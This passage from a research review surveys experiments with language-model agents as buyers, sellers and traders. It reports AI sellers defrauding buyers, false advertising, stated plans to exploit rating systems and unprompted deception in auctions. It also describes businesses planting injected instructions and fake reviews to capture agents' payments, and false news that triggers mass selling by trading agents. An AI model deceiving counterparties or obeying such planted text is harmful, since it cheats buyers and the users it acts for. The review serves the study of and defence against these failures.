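| None | GPT-5.1 | 77% | 100% | $4.66 | $1.61 | $0.64 |
| Reputation | People | 85% | 64% | $5.80 | $0.94 | $1.09 |
| Reputation | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 87% | $4.63 | $2.87 | $1.11 |
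| Verifiability | People | 88% | 53% | $5.19 | $2.18 | $2.09 |
| Verifiability | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 100% | $2.70 | $1.33 | $2.29 |
| Both | People | 93% | 36% | $5.58 | $2.59 | $2.55 |
| Both | GPT-5.1 | 100% | 99% | $2.89 | $2.91 | $2.14 |

The last column gives the figures recalculated with half of the buyers' problems small, as expected. The actual share seems to have varied by chance between markets, and it matters because a buyer with a small problem does well even when the seller always gives the cheap treatment. For GPT-5.1, the reported prices, fraud rates and earnings imply shares ranging from about 40 percent under verifiability alone to about 73 percent under reputation alone. The recalculation changes the human figures by at most 15 cents, but it changes the GPT-5.1 figures by between 77 cents and $1.76.

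With an even mix, GPT-5.1 buyers would have earned less than the $1.60 they would get for staying out, unless they had verifiability. In the market with no protection, their errors would have cost them at least 96 cents per round. Prices had fallen, but not to the $3.40 at which buying from a dishonest seller makes sense. People made the same mistake but lost about half as much.

Verifiability would have made buying worthwhile. Sellers still undertreated almost everyone, but they had to charge the low price for the cheap treatment. The recalculated figures suggest that verifiability was worth at least a dollar per round to buyers. Erlei and Meub conclude that it did little for language-model markets, which is true of sellers' honesty but seems to understate the benefit to buyers.

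The effect of reputation is smaller and less certain. It reduced undertreatment from nearly 100 to 87 percent when sellers had no stated objective, but selfish sellers undertreated everyone with or without it. Erlei and Meub report that reputation cut buyers' total earnings in the selfish market from $160 to $55, but the difference would have been only about $12 with an even mix of problems. Buyers mostly chose the cheapest seller. In the market with no protection and no stated objective, sellers with any customers averaged three, compared with 1.5 among people.

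The sellers' instructions affected fraud far more than reputation did, though a buyer usually can't see or choose its counterparty's instructions. Sellers prompted to care only about fairness undertreated 2 percent of big problems in the market without protections, and buyers earned $5.55 per round. When sellers were prompted to maximize the two sides' total payoff, buyers earned $6.23, but sellers lost 82 cents.

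### A seller who recommends products again and again

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, includes an early test of whether buyers can learn how far to trust a seller. In its persuasion game, the seller sees whether each product is good and sends the buyer a message. The buyer knows only the probability p that a product is good. A good product is worth v, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is always 1. The seller profits from every sale. The game lasts 20 rounds, so a seller who lies can lose the buyer's trust.

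In a single round, the seller would recommend everything and the buyer should ignore the message. If the seller could commit to a policy in advance, it would do best to recommend every good product and a fraction q of the bad ones, where

q = p(v − 1)/(1 − p), up to a maximum of 1

With p = 0.5 and v = 1.25, q is 0.25. Of 100 products, the seller would recommend the 50 good ones and, on average, 12.5 of the 50 bad ones. A recommended product would then be good 80 percent of the time and worth 1 on average, which is its price, so the buyer would break even. If the seller lied any more often, a buyer who followed its recommendations would lose money on average.

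Shapira and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2024. On a relative scale that puts the buyer with the lowest gains at 0, the best model, Mistral Large, scored 28.3 and people scored 54.8. Letting sellers write free text instead of a fixed yes or no seems to have hurt the model buyers. In games where the seller knew v, buyers who stayed for the whole game bought 13.6 percentage points fewer of the good products with free text and turned down 12.7 points fewer of the bad ones.

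The benchmark's 2026 competition is newer evidence, but its buyers were a mix of people, language models and rule-based programs. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, entered sellers that always recommended good products and randomly varied how often they recommended bad ones. They preregistered their main tests, which used 6,425 games.

In some games, the average product was worth at least its price, so buyers could profit by following a seller who recommended everything. These sellers made a sale in 80.7 percent of rounds, compared with 61.3 percent for honest sellers. With ideal buyers, the increase would have been about twice as large, so the buyers were too suspicious. In other games, the average product was worth less than its price, and a buyer who knew that the seller recommended everything should have bought nothing. But these sellers' sales rate was only 6.7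 percentage points lower than that of honest sellers. This is partly because buyers had to buy to discover the seller's policy. Across all the games, purchases from sellers who recommended everything fell from 78 percent in the first round to 46 percent by the sixth. Galat and Rizoiu did not measure how much buyers lost on their purchases.

A simple rule can limit a buyer's losses. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a competition with a program whose buyer stops buying from a seller who writes free text after one confirmed bad purchase, unless buying blindly would be profitable. Once they had finalized the program's rules, the buyer made at most one confirmed bad purchase per game where this rule applied. They also describe the competition's sellers as dishonest and its buyers as too distrustful.

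Whether a seller's wording affects sales is less clear. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) found a strong correlation between the moral framing of sellers' messages and buyers' purchases. But when Galat and Rizoiu assigned wording at random, persuasive messages produced slightly fewer sales than plain ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

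### Planning to exploit a rating system

Online shops often rely on public ratings to keep sellers honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a shop with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. They ran the simulation five times, for ten rounds each. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after buying. The platform fixed the prices.

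| What the seller delivers | What it advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |

To measure the sellers' intentions, the researchers asked every seller multiple-choice questions in every round and kept the answers out of the sellers' memory. Each question described a weakness in the rating system and offered one option that exploited it and one that didn't. The table gives the share of answers in which the seller chose to exploit the weakness.

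| Weakness | Stated intent to exploit it |
|---|---|
| No future ratings to protect in the last round | 100% |
| A new identity that wipes out bad reviews | 63.4% |
| An early period before buyers have any ratings | 43.4% |
| A good rating that sellers can build up with low prices | 23.2% |
| A delay before new ratings appear | 16.2% |

These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. In the question about a new identity, every seller read that it had received many bad reviews for fraud, whatever its actual record. In the question about the early period, sellers read that the market had just opened, even in round ten. Sellers who said they would cut prices to win ratings had no way to do so.

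The sellers behaved less extremely than their answers suggested. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, out of 100 seller decisions. All of them said they would sell low quality in the last round, but they can't all have done so, because high-quality items never averaged fewer than 13 per round from the second round on. Low-quality items were most common in the first round, averaging 48.2, and then averaged only 10 to 13 per round.

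Lei and colleagues report two counts of false advertising. In one table, sellers falsely listed 131.6 items per run as high quality, or 26.2 percent of all listings. In another, for a market with the same rating system, they sold 45.8 such items. Every listed item found a buyer, so the two counts should match, and they probably differ because they come from different runs. Lei and colleagues give buyers' losses only for the second count.

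### What the buyers lost, and what warranties changed

The researchers then added a warranty. A seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A successful challenge turns the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. A seller who offers the warranty earns more by being honest if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

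| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality items sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

With ratings only, buyers lost about $183 per run on falsely advertised items. If they could have seen the true quality, they would have skipped those items and gained $959 instead of $776.

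The buyers bought everything on offer and made no allowance for hidden quality. They still profited because the GPT-4o sellers were more honest than their incentives gave them reason to be. About 83 percent of the sellers' claims of high quality were true, and a buyer breaks even if half are. In theory, sellers in this market should always lie, and buyers should refuse every claim of high quality that has no warranty.

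Bad ratings also didn't reduce sellers' sales, because buyers had ample budgets and didn't have to choose between sellers. A seller that took a new identity got rid of reviews that had never lost it a sale. The experiment therefore shows how sellers respond to ratings that don't affect their sales, but not whether ratings work when buyers act on them.

False sales fell by about 70 percent with warranties, but that accounts for only $127 of the buyers' $709 improvement. Most of the rest came from the larger number of genuine high-quality goods. Buyers bought everything in both markets, so this increase must have come from sellers listing more, although Lei and colleagues suggest that warranties made buyers more confident. Sellers left more than a third of their production budget unspent with ratings only, compared with about 8 percent with warranties.

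The sales figures account exactly for the buyers' and sellers' totals without any warranty payouts. Either cheated buyers made no successful challenges, or sellers attached no warranties to their false claims. The warranties may have discouraged fraud, but they don't appear to have compensated any cheated buyers.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages about financial pressure in the sellers' shared channel. With ratings only, sellers made 7.4 to 9.8 false sales per run, depending on the message, compared with 45.8 without such messages. Warranties reduced false sales to zero when the message was about higher platform fees and to 1.0 when it was about a large loan payment due within a week. When the message was about a price war, sellers made 8.0 false sales with warranties and 9.8 without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in five runs.

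## Do agents believe false claims made by the other side?

The GPT-4o buyers in the rating experiment bought everything on offer, so we can't tell from their purchases whether they believed the sellers. To test belief, experimenters have to change what a business claims while keeping what it sells the same, as Microsoft did in 2025. Invented awards and reviews had little effect on the strongest models but won extra business from some small ones. The worst failures happened when agents mistook text for instructions, and these did not depend on belief.

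### Belief and obedience

A counterparty can mislead an agent in three ways:

- false claims about the goods or the speaker, such as an exaggerated condition, an invented award or a made-up budget
- social pressure, such as invented popularity or a warning meant to frighten the agent away from competitors
- injected instructions, which are text in a message or product description that the agent mistakes for an order from the person or company it works for

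False claims and social pressure work by changing what the agent believes about the deal. For example, a restaurant might invent 50 glowing reviews so that the agent concludes the food is good. Better judgment of evidence helps against these tactics. An instruction injected into a seller's text can work even on an agent that has judged every restaurant correctly, because the agent obeys it instead of choosing. To resist such an instruction, the agent has to recognize that a seller's text has no authority over it.

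### How much an unverifiable claim is worth

An agent that can't check a claim should ask how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. In the lemons example, half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $3,000. Suppose every owner of a good car advertises it as good, and so does a fraction q of the lemon owners. A car advertised as good is then worth on average

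(10,000 + 3,000q)/(1 + q)

A car whose owner says it is good is worth $10,000 on average if no lemon owner lies, $8,600 if a quarter of them do, and $6,500 if they all do. An average car is also worth $6,500 without any claim, so the buyer learns nothing from a claim that every seller would make. Owners of good cars won't accept less than $8,000, so their cars can sell only if at most 40 percent of lemon owners lie.

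The odds that a claim is true are the odds before the agent heard it, multiplied by how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the speaker can profit from lying without penalty, that multiplier is close to 1, however detailed or sincere the wording. It is higher if a seller who lies would have to make a warranty payment or would lose future customers. A seller who admits a defect deserves more trust, since the admission lowers the price.

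Sometimes the agent doesn't need to decide whether a claim is true. Suppose a seller values a bag of coffee at $4 and the buyer says it can't pay more than $2. The seller should refuse $2 either way, because if the claim is true, no profitable deal exists, and if it is false, the seller should hold out for more.

### Fake awards, fake reviews and fake instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The main version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if the business met every requirement, including extras such as outdoor seating, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who pays $18 for an order with an average price of $20 gains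 $22 if the restaurant meets every requirement and loses $18 if it doesn't.

The researchers list six manipulation strategies, but one is an honest control. In the other five, a business added something to its public description:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- false warnings about competitors
- a basic injected instruction to choose the business
- a stronger injected instruction, written as an emergency alert with false allegations against competitors

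The strongest attack therefore combined an instruction with false claims. The researchers measured how many payments the manipulative businesses received, up to three. The table summarizes the results as they describe them.

| Customer's model | Invented awards | Invented popularity | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
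| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Unclear | Unclear | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments | More payments | Often took all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments | More payments | Often took all payments |

Bansal and colleagues plot appeals to awards and to popularity separately, but they discuss them together and give no numbers for either. They write that GPT-4o also paid manipulative businesses more under ordinary persuasion, but the only models they name as swayed by awards and popularity are GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to be informative.

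InfoQ (2025) and Microsoft's announcement both reported that GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative agent under injected instructions, whereas the *Magentic Marketplace* paper says this happened "often". The announcement also says Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but its own chart and the paper name Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft describes GPT-4.1 in a caption as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper counts both among the resistant models.

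A diverted payment also isn't necessarily a loss to the customer. A customer who picks a restaurant for its fake award loses nothing if the restaurant has everything the customer wanted at a competitive price. The researchers report where the money went, so we can tell which models lies can sway, but they don't report how much worse off the customers were.

### Taking the first offer

A business in this market could also win customers by replying quickly. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B took the first proposal every time in Microsoft's charted results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7 percent. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when choosing a contractor it still took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third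 only 13.3 percent.

These percentages probably come from few purchases. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which would fit three customers in each of five runs. The maximum of three payments in the manipulation test suggests a similar size. The announcement gives 100 customers and 300 businesses for every experiment, but the paper does not state the size of these two tests.

Accepting the first offer isn't always a mistake, since an agent loses nothing by it if the businesses are identical. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of whether the order of search results mattered, and they may have been identical here too.

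When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results in the full market from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them. An agent that accepts the first offer also misses the easiest way to check an exaggerated claim, which is to compare it with competitors' offers.

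### Stranger stories and newer models

All the models in Magentic Marketplace date from 2025 or earlier. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) followed it up at Microsoft with *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, which tested less familiar lies. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies, many of them absurd. Some buyers cited fictional treaties, and others made up technical limits on what they could pay.

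Each negotiation had one buyer and one seller, who traded coffee beans over five turns. The seller valued a bean at $4 and the buyer at $8. The researchers counted a seller as vulnerable if it accepted less than $4.

| Seller's model | Negotiations in which the seller lost money |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The stories probably caused GPT-5.1's losses. When GPT-5.1 bargained against itself without the stories, neither side lost money in any of 1,000 negotiations. If ordinary errors caused losses in 0.5 percent of negotiations, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be less than 1 percent. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for Qwen3-4B, and weak models sometimes accept losing deals even when no one deceives them, as GPT-4o-mini did in the supply-contract negotiations.

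Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check, which would prevent these losses. The count leaves out milder harm, such as when a seller believes a buyer's false claim about its budget and accepts $4.10 instead of $6. That seller gives up nearly half the surplus but isn't counted as vulnerable.

Microsoft's newer *SocialReasoning-Bench* does measure that kind of loss. Its agents negotiate for a user against a counterparty that has its own goals and private information and may be hostile. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the marketplace task, most agents gave up nearly all the surplus, even when their prompts included defensive advice. Hostile counterparties succeeded with false authority, invented popularity, fear and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance when choosing a restaurant therefore may not carry over to its successor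 in a negotiation. But poor bargaining alone can lose the surplus, so these results don't show how much of the loss came from believing lies.

### Sellers with orders to cheat

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users order their agents to deceive. They simulated three marketplaces for second-hand goods, each with 100 agents that both bought and sold, for 30 simulated days. One market ran on GPT-5.5, one on GPT-5.4-mini and one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then copied each market, used the model they wanted to test for 20 of the agents, and ran the copy for seven more days.

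The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. In some copies, the researchers added orders to get money from other agents by, for example, exaggerating an item's condition or selling items the agent didn't have. The table shows how many of the tested sellers' agreed deals were completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

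| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Orders to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

With ordinary instructions, most of the bad sales seem to have come from carelessness. The tested sellers tried to exaggerate the condition of only nine items, but sold 58 that they had also promised to someone else. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107, although the instructions did not ask for rule-breaking.

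When sellers were told to cheat, a buyer's risk depended heavily on the seller's model. GPT-5.4 tried to exaggerate the condition of 677 items, while GPT-5.5 tried this with three. GPT-5.4-mini tried to list 22 items it didn't own under either set of instructions, so its steady results don't mean it was honest.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how other agents responded. The next table adds up their counts for all five models under orders to cheat.

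| False claim | Reached other agents | Another agent responded | Led to a completed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated condition | 1,054 | 282 | 142 |
| Item the seller never had | 233 | 95 | 61 |
| Invented reputation | 30 | 0 | 0 |

No agent acted on an invented reputation in the 30-day markets either, where such claims reached other agents 282 times. These claims may have failed because agents could look up each other's profiles, while an item's true condition was much harder to check. The response rate for exaggerated listings was 27 percent, but a response doesn't prove belief, because it could be a question or a request to inspect the item. The researchers also don't give the response rate for honest listings, so the 27 percent rate doesn't show whether buyers were suspicious.

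Even the completed sales are weak evidence that buyers trusted the sellers. In 356 of the 370 bad sales under orders to cheat, the buyer inspected the item before confirming the purchase. But the simulated inspection returned a quality value stored with the listing, not the item's true condition, which the researchers kept in a separate record. Some buyers therefore "inspected" items that the seller didn't have and then confirmed the purchase, whereas a real inspection would have revealed that the item was missing.

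Orders to cheat raised a tested seller agent's average earnings from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of items it never had. The researchers then recalculated the results assuming that every inspection would reveal the problem and every buyer would then refuse. Average earnings became $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with orders to cheat, so effective inspections would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating. The researchers give no matching figure for buyers' losses.

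### One seller behind many names

A dishonest seller can make its claims look independent by posting them under several names. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers, 12 buyers and 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and gave each identity its own writing style. When an identity's share of positive reviews fell below 30 percent, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 80 percent.

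Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, with the sellers' ratings, and could buy at most one car per round. They knew the true quality of the last ten cars they had bought. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

The buyers were often skeptical. When the deceiver controlled three of the 12 seller identities, it received less than 5 percent of the sellers' revenue. When it controlled nine, or 75 percent, it received only 10 to 17 percent. Buyers running on Gemini gave it the least. As fraud became more common, buyers passed on more cars, and the number of bids fell from about ten per round to six.

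Buyers can lose a lot of money even when a deceptive seller takes only a small share of revenue. A car in mint condition was worth $50,000 to a buyer, and one in poor condition was worth $5,000. At a price of $45,000, a buyer gains $5,000 from an honest sale and loses $40,000 from a fraudulent one, so one fraud cancels the gain from eight honest sales. If every car sold at that price, buyers as a group would lose money once the deceiver's share passed 11 percent. In the market with six false identities, Gemini buyers lost heavily on average.

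Much of this loss was avoidable, because the buyers had useful evidence. Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings, while ratings for the deceiver's identities fell to between 40 and 50 percent. Karten and colleagues report that buyers didn't use this difference systematically. Prompting Gemini buyers to compare each claim with the price, the seller's rating and their own past purchases cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent and brought buyers close to breaking even, without reducing trade much.

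The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to detect the false identities. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent as the training markets became more dishonest. The model had most of this skill before the training, which suggests that detecting a seller's false identity is easier than consistently refusing to buy from that seller.

### Counting lies instead of losses

Some experiments measure how often models deceive but not whether the deception works. In the art auctions of *Do Language Models Deceive?*, models behaved deceptively in 44 percent of competitive interactions without being told to. For example, a model might pretend not to want a work that it wanted. The models themselves classified these tactics. The abstract does not report any loss to the deceived bidders.

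The auctions suggest that a forger might profit by giving models false documents about where an artwork came from. Models recognized masterpieces by sight but assigned them very little value without documents showing their origin. When the researchers supplied this information, the valuations rose by orders of magnitude.

Deception rates also depend on how experimenters set up and score the interaction. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources together, using prompts that didn't mention deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived one another in 28.65 percent of messages, compared with 21.65 percent for competing agents. If deception is more common where agents have less to gain from it, a high rate doesn't imply large losses.

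*When Agents Lie* comes closer to measuring how much agents lose through misplaced trust, although it studies repeated games rather than markets. Agents announced what they planned to do before acting. Some models treated these announcements as commitments, while others treated them as non-binding. When the two kinds played together, their payoffs differed by up to 5 points. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

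### Customers who talked a shop into bad deals

Outside simulations, people have also talked AI agents into bad deals with real goods at stake. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, and customers talked it into poor deals. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case that the Wall Street Journal documented, in which reporters dealt with an AI agent running a vending machine. The reporters said they needed a PlayStation for marketing and free snacks for a company event, and they showed the agent fake official documents. The agent gave away snacks and agreed to sell at a loss.

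The reporters made claims mainly about themselves and their purposes, things they knew and the agent did not. The forged documents were no better evidence than the spoken claims, because anyone can easily produce a convincing document. A fixed minimum price would also have prevented these sales at a loss, even if the agent had believed every claim.

The case shows that people can cause real losses with false claims, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary shop. The reporters were trying to manipulate the agent, and most customers don't forge documents. An agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks politely would also lose money, without believing anything false. To test whether false claims make a difference, an experimenter could have some customers ask for the same discount without giving a reason.

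## What happens to language-model traders when others know more?

The people who fooled the vending-machine agent had to talk to it. Traders in a financial market usually exchange no messages and don't know who is on the other side, so they have to infer what other traders know from the orders those traders place. Some investors now leave this to a language model. The brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts and had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

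Language-model traders have lost heavily in simulations, but mostly because they misread information or all traded the same way at once. Few studies have tested them directly against better-informed opponents.

### Why a dealer loses money to informed traders

A dealer, or market maker, posts a price at which it will sell an asset and a lower price at which it will buy, and the gap between them is the spread. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed that a dealer needs a spread even if it has no running costs, because some customers know more than it does. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) bases an automated dealer on their model.

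Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and 30 percent of traders know which. They buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90, while everyone else buys or sells at random. The next order is a purchase with probability 0.65 if the asset is worth $110 (0.30 from informed traders and 0.35 from the rest) and 0.35 if it is worth $90. After a buy order, the asset is therefore worth on average

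0.65 × 110 + 0.35 × 90 = 103

A dealer who sells at $101 loses an average of $2 per sale, even though the asset was worth $100 on average before the order. Uninformed buyers account for 70 percent of sales, and the dealer makes an average of $1 on each of those. In the other 30 percent, the dealer sells informed buyers an asset worth $110 and loses $9. This is adverse selection, as in the acquiring-a-company game.

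| Share of traders who know the value | Break-even selling price | Average result of selling at $101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | +$1 |
| 10% | $101 | $0 |
| 30% | $103 | −$2 |
| 60% | $106 | −$5 |

When 30 percent of traders are informed, the dealer breaks even by selling at $103 and buying at $97. It loses $7 on each trade with an informed trader and makes $3 on each trade with an uninformed one. Uninformed traders therefore cover the dealer's losses to informed traders through the spread, even if they make no mistakes and never trade directly with an informed trader.

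The dealer should also move its prices after each order. A second purchase in a row would raise the asset's expected value from $103 to about $105.50. Informed traders push the price toward the true value, which reduces the profit they can later make from the dealer. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, found a related pattern in simulations where the dealers were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models. Informed orders hurt the dealers most when few traders were informed. As the informed share grew, dealers' profits tended to rise, which the researchers attribute to more accurate prices.

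### Language models as the informed traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, noise traders who placed random orders, and a dealer. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The dealer followed a fixed formula, keeping a constant 0.5 percent spread around a reference price that moved only in response to the balance of buy and sell orders.

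The researchers replaced noise traders with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using one model at a time. The models were the informed side because they received a noisy signal of the true value. Just after the true value jumped to $120, they could buy from the dealer for little more than $100. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models.

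When only language models traded, the price differed from value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, so the result doesn't show better judgment. Ross and colleagues measured price errors, not profits, and the dealer did not widen its spread to protect itself. The experiment therefore shows that models can trade on good information, but it doesn't show how they fare against better-informed traders.

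### When every trader reads the same false story

The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every model's prompt in every round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, the price still followed the true value better than it did with noise traders alone. In another condition, all eight comments claimed that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure.

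A model that accepted this would value a $120 asset at between $92 and $96, so it would sell at $100 and give up $20 a share. With only language models in the market, price errors reached five to seven times those in the noise-only market. Only 54 percent of Haiku's orders, 68 percent of Gemini's and 42 percent of Sonnet's moved the price toward the true value, compared with all of their orders under the generic commentary. The comments gave an instruction as well as a false claim, so the models may in some cases have been obeying the instruction rather than believing the claim.

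The errors did so much damage because the traders shared them. If N traders make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In a separate test without the false commentary, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging eight models with independent errors would have reduced this to about 0.003, but the actual floor was 0.010.

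More capable models resembled each other more, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these findings. Still, a user can't assume that switching to another company's leading model will avoid the crowd's mistakes.

### Planted news and trading decisions

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how false news affected about 10,000 trading decisions involving 15 US stocks, mainly with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for text that tried to override its instructions. The agent committed, on average, about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power.

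In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, by contrast, injected instructions did more harm than false claims. The difference makes sense because a trading agent's job is to act on news. Even an agent that ignores a stranger's orders can trade on a false report, because doing so is consistent with its own instructions.

However, a changed decision does not necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares, so an agent that ignored all news would have scored perfectly. Some changes may also have been random, although the 14 percent figure suggests a limit on how many. Larger models gave only partial protection. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of manipulation, but fabricated facts still changed its decisions 93 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

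Two other experiments measured returns. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes an earlier study in which altered headlines lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. In *TradeTrap* (2025), researchers replayed historical prices and gave an agent fabricated news about some of the stocks. Its returns fell toward the market benchmark, below what the same agent earned with genuine news. The agent lost by trading on this news at real prices, and its opponents didn't need to know that the news was false.

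### Missing safeguards in published trading systems

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for language-model trading systems. No paper described a system that checks both a news item's source and whether a second source confirms it. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had public code, none of which enforced a maximum position or loss outside the model. These were research prototypes that could not place real orders, so the gaps would matter only if someone connected the prototypes to a brokerage account.

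The researchers then gave three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and a false, unsourced report of bad news. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time, nearly always the whole position.

The models responded differently to different false reports. Luna usually held its shares when shown two historical hoaxes, and most of its replies included a request for confirmation. Gemini often identified one of them as a known hoax, but after the researchers changed a single name in it, Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases. It had apparently relied on memory of the event rather than an assessment of the evidence.

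To estimate the cost, Wang and Saxena built a market for a stock that was always worth $100. Each simulated agent held 300 shares and bought or sold at the rates measured for the real models. Other traders knew the true value and bought whenever the price fell below it. With 400 agents, one false headline lowered the price by almost 10 percent at its lowest point. The agents' owners lost an average of 5.2 percent of their holdings, or about $1,560 each, compared with keeping the shares.

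An agent selling alone would have lost very little. The false headline by itself lowered the price by only 0.1 percent, and selling 300 shares would have lowered it by another 12 cents. The agents lost money because the headline led them to sell at nearly the same time, and the traders who knew the true value bought their shares cheaply.

The agents lost about as much when the news was accurate. When the stock's value really fell by 8 percent, they sold so heavily that the price dropped 10 to 11 percent below the new value. Their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares.

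DeepSeek agents also sold after price falls unrelated to the stock's value. They lost by selling when other people's orders carried no information, unlike the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's example, who loses by treating orders as uninformative. The table shows the deepest average price fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguards | False headline | Large sale by another trader | Very large, faster sale |
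|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

Requiring a second source helped only against false news, while the automatic halt worked against all three shocks and did not depend on identifying the cause. The loss limit worked because it stopped an agent from trading. When a rule instead sold an agent's shares after a 3 percent loss, each round of sales triggered more, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

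The size of these effects depends on the simulated market, which was simplified and about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. Every simulated agent also followed a policy based on only nine answers per market situation, so real agents with different owners, prompts and positions might sell less uniformly.

### Losing money to a dealer that knows nothing

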